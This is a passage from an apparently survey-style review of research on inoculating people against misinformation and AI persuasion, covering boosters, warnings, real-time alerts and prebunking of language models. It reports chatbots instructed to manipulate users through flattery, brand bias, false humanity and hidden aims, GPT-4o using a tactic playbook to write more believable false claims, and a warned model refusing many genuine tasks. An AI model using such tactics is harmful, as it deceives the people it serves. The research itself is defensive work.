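Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid this confusion by telling people that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. They chose their techniques by using an AI model to identify the persuasive tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, rather than by picking a few familiar ones. They sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims.

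In July 2026, they tested the resulting "playbook" on 749 adults in the United States. Participants in two conditions read about the 13 groups of strategies, how common each one is and which ones tend to appear together. They then practised identifying the strategies in three claims, with feedback. One of these conditions also included the reminder about persuasive wording. In three comparison conditions, participants received only the reminder, only a prompt to consider accuracy, or nothing.

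Each person then rated how believable seven true claims and 13 false ones were, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written the false claims. The main measure was the difference between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

The full lesson with the reminder increased this difference by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The lesson seemed to help more with claims on subjects that participants described as unfamiliar, where the difference increased by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar subjects. The 0.42 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80.

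Participants rated their familiarity with each claim after the lesson, so the lesson might have affected those ratings. People were also more likely to drop out if they had to study the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

The lesson did not appear to make people distrust true claims, whose average rating was about 5.1 in every group. This is encouraging because each person rated several true claims, and these concerned the same events as the false ones. A different measure, the probability of rating a true claim above a false one, rose from 76% without a lesson to 80% with the full lesson, but the increase was barely significant and Guo and colleagues had chosen the other measure as their main one.

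When participants explained their ratings of false claims, they named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of cases after the full lesson, compared with 1.3% with no lesson. Some may have used the lesson without saying so, but there is little direct evidence that they worked through the list.

The reminder had a clearer effect on an AI model. Guo and colleagues gave the same lessons to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had it rate claims for which it reported no factual basis. Without a lesson, the model rated true claims 0.88 points above false ones. Learning the strategies alone reduced this gap to 0.44, because the model became more suspicious of true claims. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. People didn't show the same loss of trust when they learned the strategies alone, so the reminder may matter less for them.

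This test used claims that participants had not seen in training, but it couldn't show whether they would recognise an unfamiliar strategy. The 13 groups together cover more than 99.9% of the fact-checked claims, which left almost none outside them to test. Categories this broad may also cover most true claims. Guo and colleagues measured how common the strategies are in a collection where only 4% of claims were rated true, so their results are weak evidence of how well each strategy distinguishes true claims from false ones.

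The playbook can also help people who want to mislead. Guo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o and asked for more false claims. AI models simulating ordinary readers rated these claims more believable than those GPT-4o had written without the playbook (an average of 2.94 versus 2.68). When the simulated readers were also given the full lesson, their average rating of the playbook-based claims fell to 0.32 points below the original 2.68. But Guo and colleagues didn't train GPT-4o on these readers' ratings, as a developer might.

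## How long inoculation lasts

Most tests of inoculation take place within minutes of the lesson, but a rater would need the benefit to last for months. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how quickly the benefit fades in five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The lesson was a text in one experiment, a game in another and a video in the other three. Some participants also got a booster about ten days after the lesson.

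### A text, a game and a video

The lesson prepared people for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. After reading the petition, participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that humans are causing it. The right answer is 97%. Without the lesson, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who read the lesson just before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

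Participants played the game Bad News and then rated the reliability of misleading posts. The video explained how emotional language can manipulate people. Viewers rated how manipulative ten posts were, and the researchers measured how well the viewers told manipulative posts from neutral ones.

The table shows how much better trained people did than untrained people, in standard deviations. The days are medians.

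| Lesson | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25–0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days, and the game lost about two-thirds in nine. These results suggest that resistance fades fastest at the start, whereas some inoculation researchers had expected it to grow in the first days as people absorbed the lesson.

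The text still had a significant effect after 29 days, although a Bayesian analysis of the same data found only weak evidence of an effect. The game's effect seems to have faded faster, but that experiment was smaller, with about 135 people per group versus 260 for the text, so a small remaining effect would have been harder to detect.

The difference may also come from how specific each lesson was, rather than from its format. The text dealt with the same claim as the petition, so people could do well by remembering what it said about the scientific consensus. Game players had to recognise general techniques in posts they hadn't seen in the game. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effects of texts faded faster than those of games when both taught techniques. A lesson for raters would usually need to be general too, so the game's result may be the better guide to how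 fast its effect would fade.

It was unclear whether the boosters for the text and the game helped. People who read the text a second time did better after 29 days than those who read it once, but the difference of 0.19 standard deviations wasn't significant. Players who got the game's booster, a five-minute version that reviewed three techniques, remembered more about the original game than people who had played only once, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated misleading posts.

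Many participants didn't come back for later tests. In the text experiment, 24% of those due to return after ten days dropped out, as did 48% of those due after 30 days. The figures for the game were 33% and 47%. Two of the video experiments lost between 24% and 40% of the people due to return, and the last one lost 60%. Dropout rates were fairly similar in the trained and untrained groups, so dropout probably didn't cause the effects. But the people who stayed may have been more diligent than average, and they were probably older. The average age was 53 in the last video experiment and 46 in the other two, although the researchers had recruited all three samples to match the US population by age.

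### Memory or motivation

If inoculation works mainly through threat, as in McGuire's theory, people defend their beliefs because the lesson made them worry about an attack, and the effect should fade as they stop worrying. A rival explanation is that the effect fades because people forget what the lesson taught. Which explanation is right affects what a booster should include, because a new warning might restore motivation but wouldn't remind people what to look for.

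Maertens and colleagues measured memory with 12 factual questions about the lesson. They measured motivation by asking people how much they agreed with statements, for example that thinking about misinformation motivates them to resist it.

The text experiment provides good evidence that motivation doesn't explain why the effect lasted. After 29 days, people who had read the text once, twice or not at all were about equally motivated, but they differed greatly in how much they remembered. Memory was also the strongest predictor of resistance across the experiments. Motivation mattered less, and seemed to help partly by making people remember the lesson better.

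However, people who pay close attention might both remember a lesson and judge posts well, without one causing the other. The last video experiment tried to address this by randomly assigning people who had seen the lesson to watch one of four follow-up videos about nine days later. The first was unrelated to misinformation. The second used emotional music and warned of manipulation without explaining how it works. The third explained the technique again without the music or the warning. The fourth was the original video, which included the music, the warning and the explanation.

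| Second video | Gain in memory compared with the unrelated video | Advantage over untrained people in judging posts after 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| New explanation only | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The new explanation worked best. Its lead over the unrelated video is about three times the standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The warning added almost nothing, which fits the memory account. But it didn't increase people's motivation either, so we can't tell from this experiment what a more motivating booster would have done. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubted that the warning could have worked, because it gave people nothing to think through. Maertens and colleagues agreed and added the point to their paper.

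The memory account has more trouble explaining the results for the original video. Watching it again improved memory at least as much as the new explanation did, but hardly improved judgement. The memory questions were about the original video, so a second viewing would have directly helped people answer them. Perhaps a new explanation helps people apply a lesson, while a repeat mostly helps them recall it. If so, a booster for raters should explain the same errors in a new way and be judged by how well raters grade new answers, not by a quiz on the course.

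### Why a test can act as a booster

Maertens and colleagues report that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks unless people got a booster. In the last experiment, however, it was still significant after 29 days without one, probably because everyone had already taken a test immediately after the video, in which they rated ten posts. In the first video experiment, each person took only one test, either immediately or two weeks later.

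Rating a post requires people to remember the lesson and use it, which is a form of practice even if nobody tells them whether they were right. The group had already seen signs of this in experiments with Bad News, described in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021). In one experiment, 151 people played either Bad News or Tetris and then took tests at regular intervals, and the effect of Bad News lasted at least three months. In another, 194 people did the same without the regular tests, and after two months the effect was no longer significant. A third experiment, with 170 people, gave no sign that the effect lasted because people had memorised their answers to particular headlines.

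The researchers didn't randomly assign people to regular testing in these experiments, so other differences between the samples could have contributed. But if tests do work as boosters, a study that tests the same people repeatedly will overestimate how long the effect of a single lesson lasts, so the later text and game experiments used a separate group of trained people for each delay.

It's also unclear whether the benefit that lasted three months was a better ability to tell misleading posts from reliable ones or just more suspicion. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report that the signal detection reanalysis of Bad News found more suspicion but no detectable gain in discrimination, with or without regular testing. The 2025 game experiment can't resolve this because its main measure was how people rated misleading posts.

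Tests with feedback may work better. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments with 191 and 321 people who played Bad News. Some players then rated headlines and learned whether each was real, which technique it used, if any, and whether they had rated it correctly. A week later, they judged both fake and real news more accurately than players who had received no feedback, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

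Raters who regularly receive gold items with feedback are already taking tests of this kind. These items might help them remember a lesson with little extra work, if they include errors the lesson covered.

### Being corrected and learning to check

An AI system could also correct people as they work, but they may not learn to manage without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied this over four weeks. They recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, and analysed results from the remaining 67.

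Participants took part in sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they did the following:

1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. They then judged the item again.
3. They judged four new items without the chatbot.

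Accuracy was 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before them. But accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the same period, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 21-point gain depended on a chatbot that was nearly always right. The researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, which they could do without learning anything that would help them on another item.

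The later decline came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real items, so they may have lost some skill or put in less effort.

But the study doesn't show that the chatbot caused the decline, because nobody did the same task for a month without it. Participants may have become bored or tired, or the later items may have been harder. Rani and colleagues also point out that people seemed to recover between sessions, which suggests a short-lived effect of fatigue or reliance on the chatbot more than a lasting loss of ability. The study shows more firmly that three sessions of correction produced no detectable improvement in unaided judgement.

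A rater who has learned to check answers can find the problem in the next item without help, whereas a correction changes their mind about only one item. For example, an AI might correct a rater on the vaccine answer by saying that vaccine production is not a major source of greenhouse gases. The rater would then grade that answer correctly, but might still approve another that uses real chemical terms to support a false conclusion. To catch that one, the rater needs the habit of asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

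In week 4, one participant said the chatbot had stressed checking several sources but had done the checking itself, so the participant had been "fairly passive". Others came to trust the chatbot more and said it had taught them to spot fakes. Their accounts are weak evidence of learning, since the group as a whole hadn't improved.

Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though not while they were using it. This result is only just significant, and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so it may be due to chance. A direct test could randomly assign raters to an AI that states the error or one that asks where the evidence is.

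### Rumours before and after an election

Outside the laboratory, people keep meeting misleading claims after a lesson ends. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether a lesson's effect would last through the 2024 US presidential election. In the two weeks before election day, 5,432 registered voters took part, and 4,385 of them (81%) answered a second survey between 11 and 15 November, about one to three weeks after the first.

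Each lesson dealt with claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that voter lists were full of dead and impossibly old people. GPT-4o wrote the material. About nine in ten participants discussed it with a chatbot, and the rest read an article. A control group got similar material about neutral voting topics. Everyone then read two published articles that made the misleading claims.

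The table shows the effect of the lessons compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumours the lesson covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other subject | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The lesson's effects on rumours lasted past the election, but its effect on confidence in the count was no longer detectable. Supporters of a winning party usually become more confident that an election was fair, and Republicans' confidence rose sharply after their candidate won. That rise was several times as large as the lesson's original effect on confidence, so it could have hidden a small remaining benefit.

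Surprisingly, the lesson seemed to work better on rumours about the subject it hadn't covered. This may be because participants had just read misleading articles on the lesson's subject but not on the other one. The effect on the other subject looks like transfer, but all the rumours were false, so participants may only have become more suspicious of any report of a problem with elections.

The study had too few article readers to detect a small difference between the article and the chatbot. It also didn't test a booster or follow anyone past mid-November.

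### Planning the retraining

Of the inoculation studies described so far, the second Instagram poll detected an effect after the longest delay, five months, but its treated group was self-selected. The longest delay at which a randomised experiment detected an effect was three months, for Bad News with regular tests. For a lesson with no later test or booster, the longest was 29 days. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* gives similar figures of at least a week for a lesson alone and three months or more with brief reminders.

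A reviewer of the 2025 experiments objected to calling a month "long-term". The researchers replied that in memory research the term covers anything longer than a few seconds. They also expected that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, but no experiment covered here used that many.

The text experiment gives a rough idea of how to space boosters. If the text had kept losing half its effect every eight days, only about 0.07 standard deviations would have been left after 29 days, but the estimate was 0.28. So the first booster should probably come early, when people are forgetting fastest, with longer gaps between later ones.

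An experiment with Bad Vaxx, a game about vaccine misinformation, also supports an early booster (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022, *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*). Participants took one test each, on a randomly chosen day in the month after they played.

| Days after the game | Played once | Played again around day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.76 | – |
| 11–20 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.43 |
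| 21–30 | 0.31 (not significant) | 1.13 |

The researchers conclude that the effect of inoculation lasts for about ten days without a booster, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it then disappears. The estimate for the first ten days, 1.13, comes from only about 50 people and could plausibly be anything from 0.34 to 1.93.

For raters, a schedule based on these results might look like this:

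1. On the first day, raters take the lesson and then grade practice answers with feedback.
2. After seven to ten days, they get a short booster that explains the same errors with new examples, followed by more practice.
3. After about a month, they take a test on unfamiliar answers, both right and wrong. Those whose d′ has fallen get another booster.
4. After that, gold items appear regularly in their normal work, and the employer uses the results to decide when to retrain them.

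Experiments give some support for the first month of this schedule, but they tested people judging news and social media posts. The rest of the schedule is extrapolation. Essay-scoring programmes similarly make raters recalibrate to control drift in their scoring.

An employer could measure how fast its raters forget by training them on the same day and randomly choosing when to test each one. It would need about 200 trained and 200 untrained raters at each delay to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Testing each rater on more answers would reduce that number by making individual scores more precise. A small team would do better to start with the schedule above and adjust it as gold results come in.

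## Warnings given before meeting a persuasive AI

A forewarning teaches no techniques and takes seconds, while a course with boosters takes hours of paid time. In some recent experiments, a few sentences of warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence on people's opinions. But a rater has to resist wrong answers without resisting right ones, and most of these experiments didn't test that.

### Warnings about political persuasion

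In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

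In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They answered four questions on subjects such as denser housing in their neighbourhood, and chose whether a $100 donation should go to a group that fights gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the other experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some got only the general warning, and others also learned which side the model would argue.

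The model argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. After at least three exchanges, people answered the same questions again.

| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 issues, general warning | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
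| 15 issues, general warning plus the model's aim | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Naming the model's aim had no detectable extra benefit, although the intervals are wide enough to include a modest one. People's general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

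The figure of one half is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two averages probably weight the topics differently and the 8.4 is very imprecise.

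The true reduction in persuasion could also be larger than half. People who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Because the model usually argued against the starting position, this drift would look like persuasion. Suppose people moved 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and 2 points of each were drift. The warning would then have cut persuasion by two-thirds, from 6 points to 2.

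#### Why a label isn't enough

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found an effect of similar size. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim.

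People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions learned that the AI was trying to persuade them. They reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

This result may be compatible with the finding that naming the model's aim added nothing, because everyone who learned the aim in Orchinik and Rand's experiment had also read that models can have instructions to persuade. Knowing this may provide most of the protection, since which side a model is arguing for soon becomes obvious in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't test this explanation, because it revealed the chatbot's aim, method and secrecy together.

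Warnings had less effect on a shopping decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. When people were also warned in advance and each of these books was labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% chose one, and the difference was not significant. Perhaps people saw little reason to avoid a sponsored book that appealed to them. Because they were picked at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others.

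### Resisting a model that is right

A person whose view on the minimum wage moves 4 points instead of 8 has resisted persuasion, but hasn't necessarily judged the arguments better. Orchinik and Rand used political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments had no correct answers. They say warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. They measured attitudes only right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the warning would still help a week later.

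A warning that weakened all persuasion equally could make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a rater initially gives an answer a 50% chance of being correct. A sound explanation raises this to 80%, and a deceptive one to 70%. If a warning halves both effects, the figures become 65% and 60%. The rater is less convinced by the wrong answer, but the gap between the right and wrong answers has shrunk from 10 points to 5.

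Trust in AI barely changed, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that their warning was at least partly targeted. But someone can keep the same general opinion of AI and still reject a correct answer from the model they were just warned about.

Some research suggests that people still accept good evidence from an AI when they know it is meant to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a paper on chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, reports that the conversations still worked when people knew the chatbot's goal. They worked much less well only when the chatbot was instructed to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. However, telling people an AI's goal is milder than warning them that it may manipulate them.

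Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, got a less encouraging result from 897 Canadians. Some watched a two-minute video showing how AI tools could produce a fake news story and picture of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. All participants judged four genuine news items and four false ones made with AI. Viewers' odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher than non-viewers', and the increase was similar for genuine and false items. Viewers were only slightly better at telling the two apart, with an average d′ of 0.14 compared with 0.12. The items were so hard that both groups did little better than chance, and the video gave no advice on spotting fakes.

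*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) is closer to grading, because its tasks had correct answers. Its 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the advice.

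Warnings may be more useful to people who know enough to act on them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), information about the risks of AI health advice lowered general trust in it by 0.45 standard deviations. The information didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI did become more confident in their decisions, though this doesn't necessarily mean they made better ones.

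### Discrediting AI or correcting its claims

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared a warning in advance with a disclaimer and a later correction. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and rich people eventually benefit everyone. A control group read a harmless article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and answered questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

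In the first experiment, participants read a one-sided article. Before the article, some saw a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. After the article, others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

The article in the second experiment used invented evidence, such as a study by a made-up professor supposedly showing that tax incentives had increased innovation by 30%. The passage discrediting AI was longer this time and warned about fake experts and statistics. Instead of this warning, some participants got a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading, and it listed the main criticisms of the theory. Other participants got both the warning and the correction.

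The table shows roughly how much of the article's influence each approach removed. The percentages are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

| Approach | Share of the article's influence removed | General trust in AI-generated information |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (first experiment) | 10% (not significant) | No significant change |
| Discrediting AI in advance (first experiment) | 11% (not significant) | Lower |
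| Discrediting AI in advance (second experiment) | 30% (not significant) | Lower |
| Correction afterwards (second experiment) | 43% | No significant change |
| Both (second experiment) | 76% | Lower |

In both experiments, discrediting AI lowered trust but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. People can distrust AI in general and still believe a particular argument. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Raters who know that AI sometimes invents experts still can't tell from that whether this professor exists. They could look the professor up, but participants weren't asked to check anything.

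However, these experiments had only about 100 people per group, so they could have missed a useful effect. Both estimates for discrediting AI are consistent with a reduction as large as the one in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. The difference between discrediting AI and correcting the article could also be due to chance.

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested a similar warning in an experiment with 400 people, who read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining in advance how AI can mislead reduced the misleading article's influence, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither version removed it completely.

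The correction is hard to use in rating because someone must already know that the answer is wrong. An employer who knows that needs a rater's verdict only to test the rater or give them practice.

Spearing and colleagues asked only about trust in AI-generated information in general, and they acknowledge that they couldn't examine how people would respond to accurate AI content after a warning. The fall in general trust is a reason to suspect that people would reject accurate content more often, but the experiments can't confirm this.

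### Giving the same preparation to language models

Researchers have also tried warnings and prebunking on language models. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a model first checks a text for five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. The model then uses its analysis, along with a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, to decide whether the text is disinformation.

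Compared with ordinary prompts, the method raised the average score of five models from 0.716 to 0.778 on English texts, an improvement of 9%. In six other languages, the average improvement was about 20%. The score, called F1, combines correct detections with both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

But F1 can rise when a judge only becomes more suspicious. For the warned rater in the first worked example, F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 if half of all answers were wrong, even though d′ fell slightly. Modzelewski and colleagues also didn't test the warning without the analysis, so it's unclear what the warning contributed.

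*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning by itself with full prebunking messages, which added a weakened example of misleading content and a refutation. Three models rated the credibility of genuine public information and AI-written stories. In all three, the warning alone widened the gap between the two average ratings more than any full message did.

In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the full messages raised the ratings of the AI-written stories by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers had asked for misleading stories, but of the 150 they checked, 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, 8 were misleading and none were verifiably false. The higher ratings therefore don't show that prebunking made the model believe falsehoods.

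#### From judgements to actions

Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart. For example, a false notice might say that a bank account is locked and ask for a one-time code. Each model rated a notice's credibility, then received a user's request to follow the notice's instructions. It had simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and updating calendars. The warning said that urgent administrative messages are often fraudulent and told the model to verify them through an independent official channel.

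| Model | False notices acted on, no warning | False notices acted on, with warning | Genuine notices acted on, no warning | Genuine notices acted on, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reduced harmful actions in most of the models, and neither of the two full prebunking messages reduced them further in any model. But the warning also stopped Gemini from completing nearly half of the genuine tasks it would otherwise have completed. Gemini's and Llama's credibility ratings became better at separating false notices from genuine ones. If not acting counts as flagging a notice, though, their actions became worse at it, with d′ falling from about 1.8 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 1.1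 to 0.7 for Llama.

The models had no tool for checking a notice through an official channel, so they couldn't follow the warning's advice. A rater who is told to be careful but has no time to check sources is in a similar position, and may also reject more answers, both right and wrong.

Training on examples worked better than the warning. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama and the smaller Gemma model to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the actions requested in 249 genuine ones. They then tested the models on 204 real scams and false claims, and on 203 genuine requests.

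| Model | Real attacks acted on, before and after training | Genuine requests completed, before and after training | d′, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 27% | 98% → 97% | 1.2 → 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% → 16% | 98% → 84% | 0.8 → 2.0 |

In this test, the models again rated each message's credibility before acting. When the researchers removed that step, the trained Llama acted on 71% of the attacks and the trained Gemma on 44%. Much of the protection therefore depended on asking for the rating first.

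## Lessons beforehand compared with alerts during the conversation

People warned in advance have to remember the warning and work out when it applies. Software can do this for them by monitoring the conversation and alerting them to suspicious replies. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that such alerts help, at least while the software is running.

### A briefing or a barking dog

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared briefings with alerts among 150 people in the United States. Each person used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The chatbot was mostly helpful, but for 10 of its 28 replies it had instructions to manipulate the user. Each task included one example of each of these types:

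- **Flattery:** praising the user's taste before making a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** describing one option warmly and at length, and the alternative in one plain sentence.
- **False humanity:** claiming a memory or physical sensation, such as the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** introducing a topic the user hadn't asked about as if it followed from their question.
- **Harmful advice:** for example, suggesting that the presentation include clients' names.

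After each of these replies, participants chose whether to do what the chatbot favoured. The compliance rate is the share of times they did.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Before starting, two groups read a briefing that defined the five types of manipulation, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two had no briefing but saw an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate AI model detected manipulation, the dog barked and a message appeared with the suspected type and a prompt to reconsider the reply. One group could dismiss this message, while the other had to write a response before continuing.

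| Help | Compliance | Manipulative replies that participants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts with a required written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alerts without a written response reduced compliance significantly. The effect was clearest in the choice of hotel. The chatbot described one hotel as "a boutique gem", although it cost more and had lower Google ratings than the other. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got alerts they could dismiss.

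Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the written response to make alerts more effective, because making people stop and think had reduced over-reliance on AI in some earlier experiments with single decisions. They suggest that writing may have distracted participants from the chatbot's reply, but they didn't measure attention. The difference between the two alert groups wasn't significant, so the writing may have had no effect.

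The alerts were also easier to use than the briefings. People who read a briefing had to remember five definitions and spot the manipulation among ordinary replies, whereas an alert pointed to the suspicious reply just before they made their choice.

### What 30 people per group can show

With 30 people per group and this much variation among individuals, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points and will often miss smaller ones. The intervals in this table are rough calculations from the published averages and standard deviations, and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

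| Comparison | Difference in compliance | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and no help | 18 points lower | 8 to 28 points lower |
| Briefing and no help | 12 points lower | 2 to 21 points lower |
| Alerts with a written response and no help | 9 points lower | 18 points lower to 0.5 higher |
| Alerts and briefing | 6 points lower | 17 points lower to 4 higher |

The experiment is fairly good evidence that dismissable alerts reduced compliance. The observed reduction was 18 points, but the true reduction could be less than 9 points or more than 27.

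Briefings probably helped too, although the difference between the briefing and no help was not significant after the researchers corrected for comparing every pair of groups. It would probably have been significant as the only comparison. Combining the two briefing groups, which the researchers didn't do, gives a reduction of 12 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20.

The experiment also doesn't show that alerts work better than briefings, because the six-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. An experiment would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

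### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted examples. Dismissable alerts reduced compliance but did not detectably increase flagging. People who got the alerts were also no more likely to report afterwards that the chatbot had been manipulative.

People didn't always resist the types of manipulation they noticed. They flagged false humanity most often, in 14% of cases, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with it. They flagged only 4% of the flattery and followed 77% of those suggestions. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more replies but complied about as often as everyone else.

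Other research has found a similar gap between recognising manipulation and making better judgements. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Inoculation lessons can teach people to recognise emotional manipulation without improving their judgement of news.

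The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Flagging was optional, and people who had just seen an alert may have thought it pointless to flag the same reply. Complying also wasn't always a mistake, since a bakery may be worth visiting even though the chatbot has never smelled its bread. The hotel choice was a better test because one option was worse on both price and ratings.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only after manipulative replies, so they could not tell whether people who got alerts also rejected more of the chatbot's good suggestions. Short warnings raise the same concern.

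### Playing the part of a language model

A lesson could also explain why AI models become persuasive in the first place. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. It has three stages:

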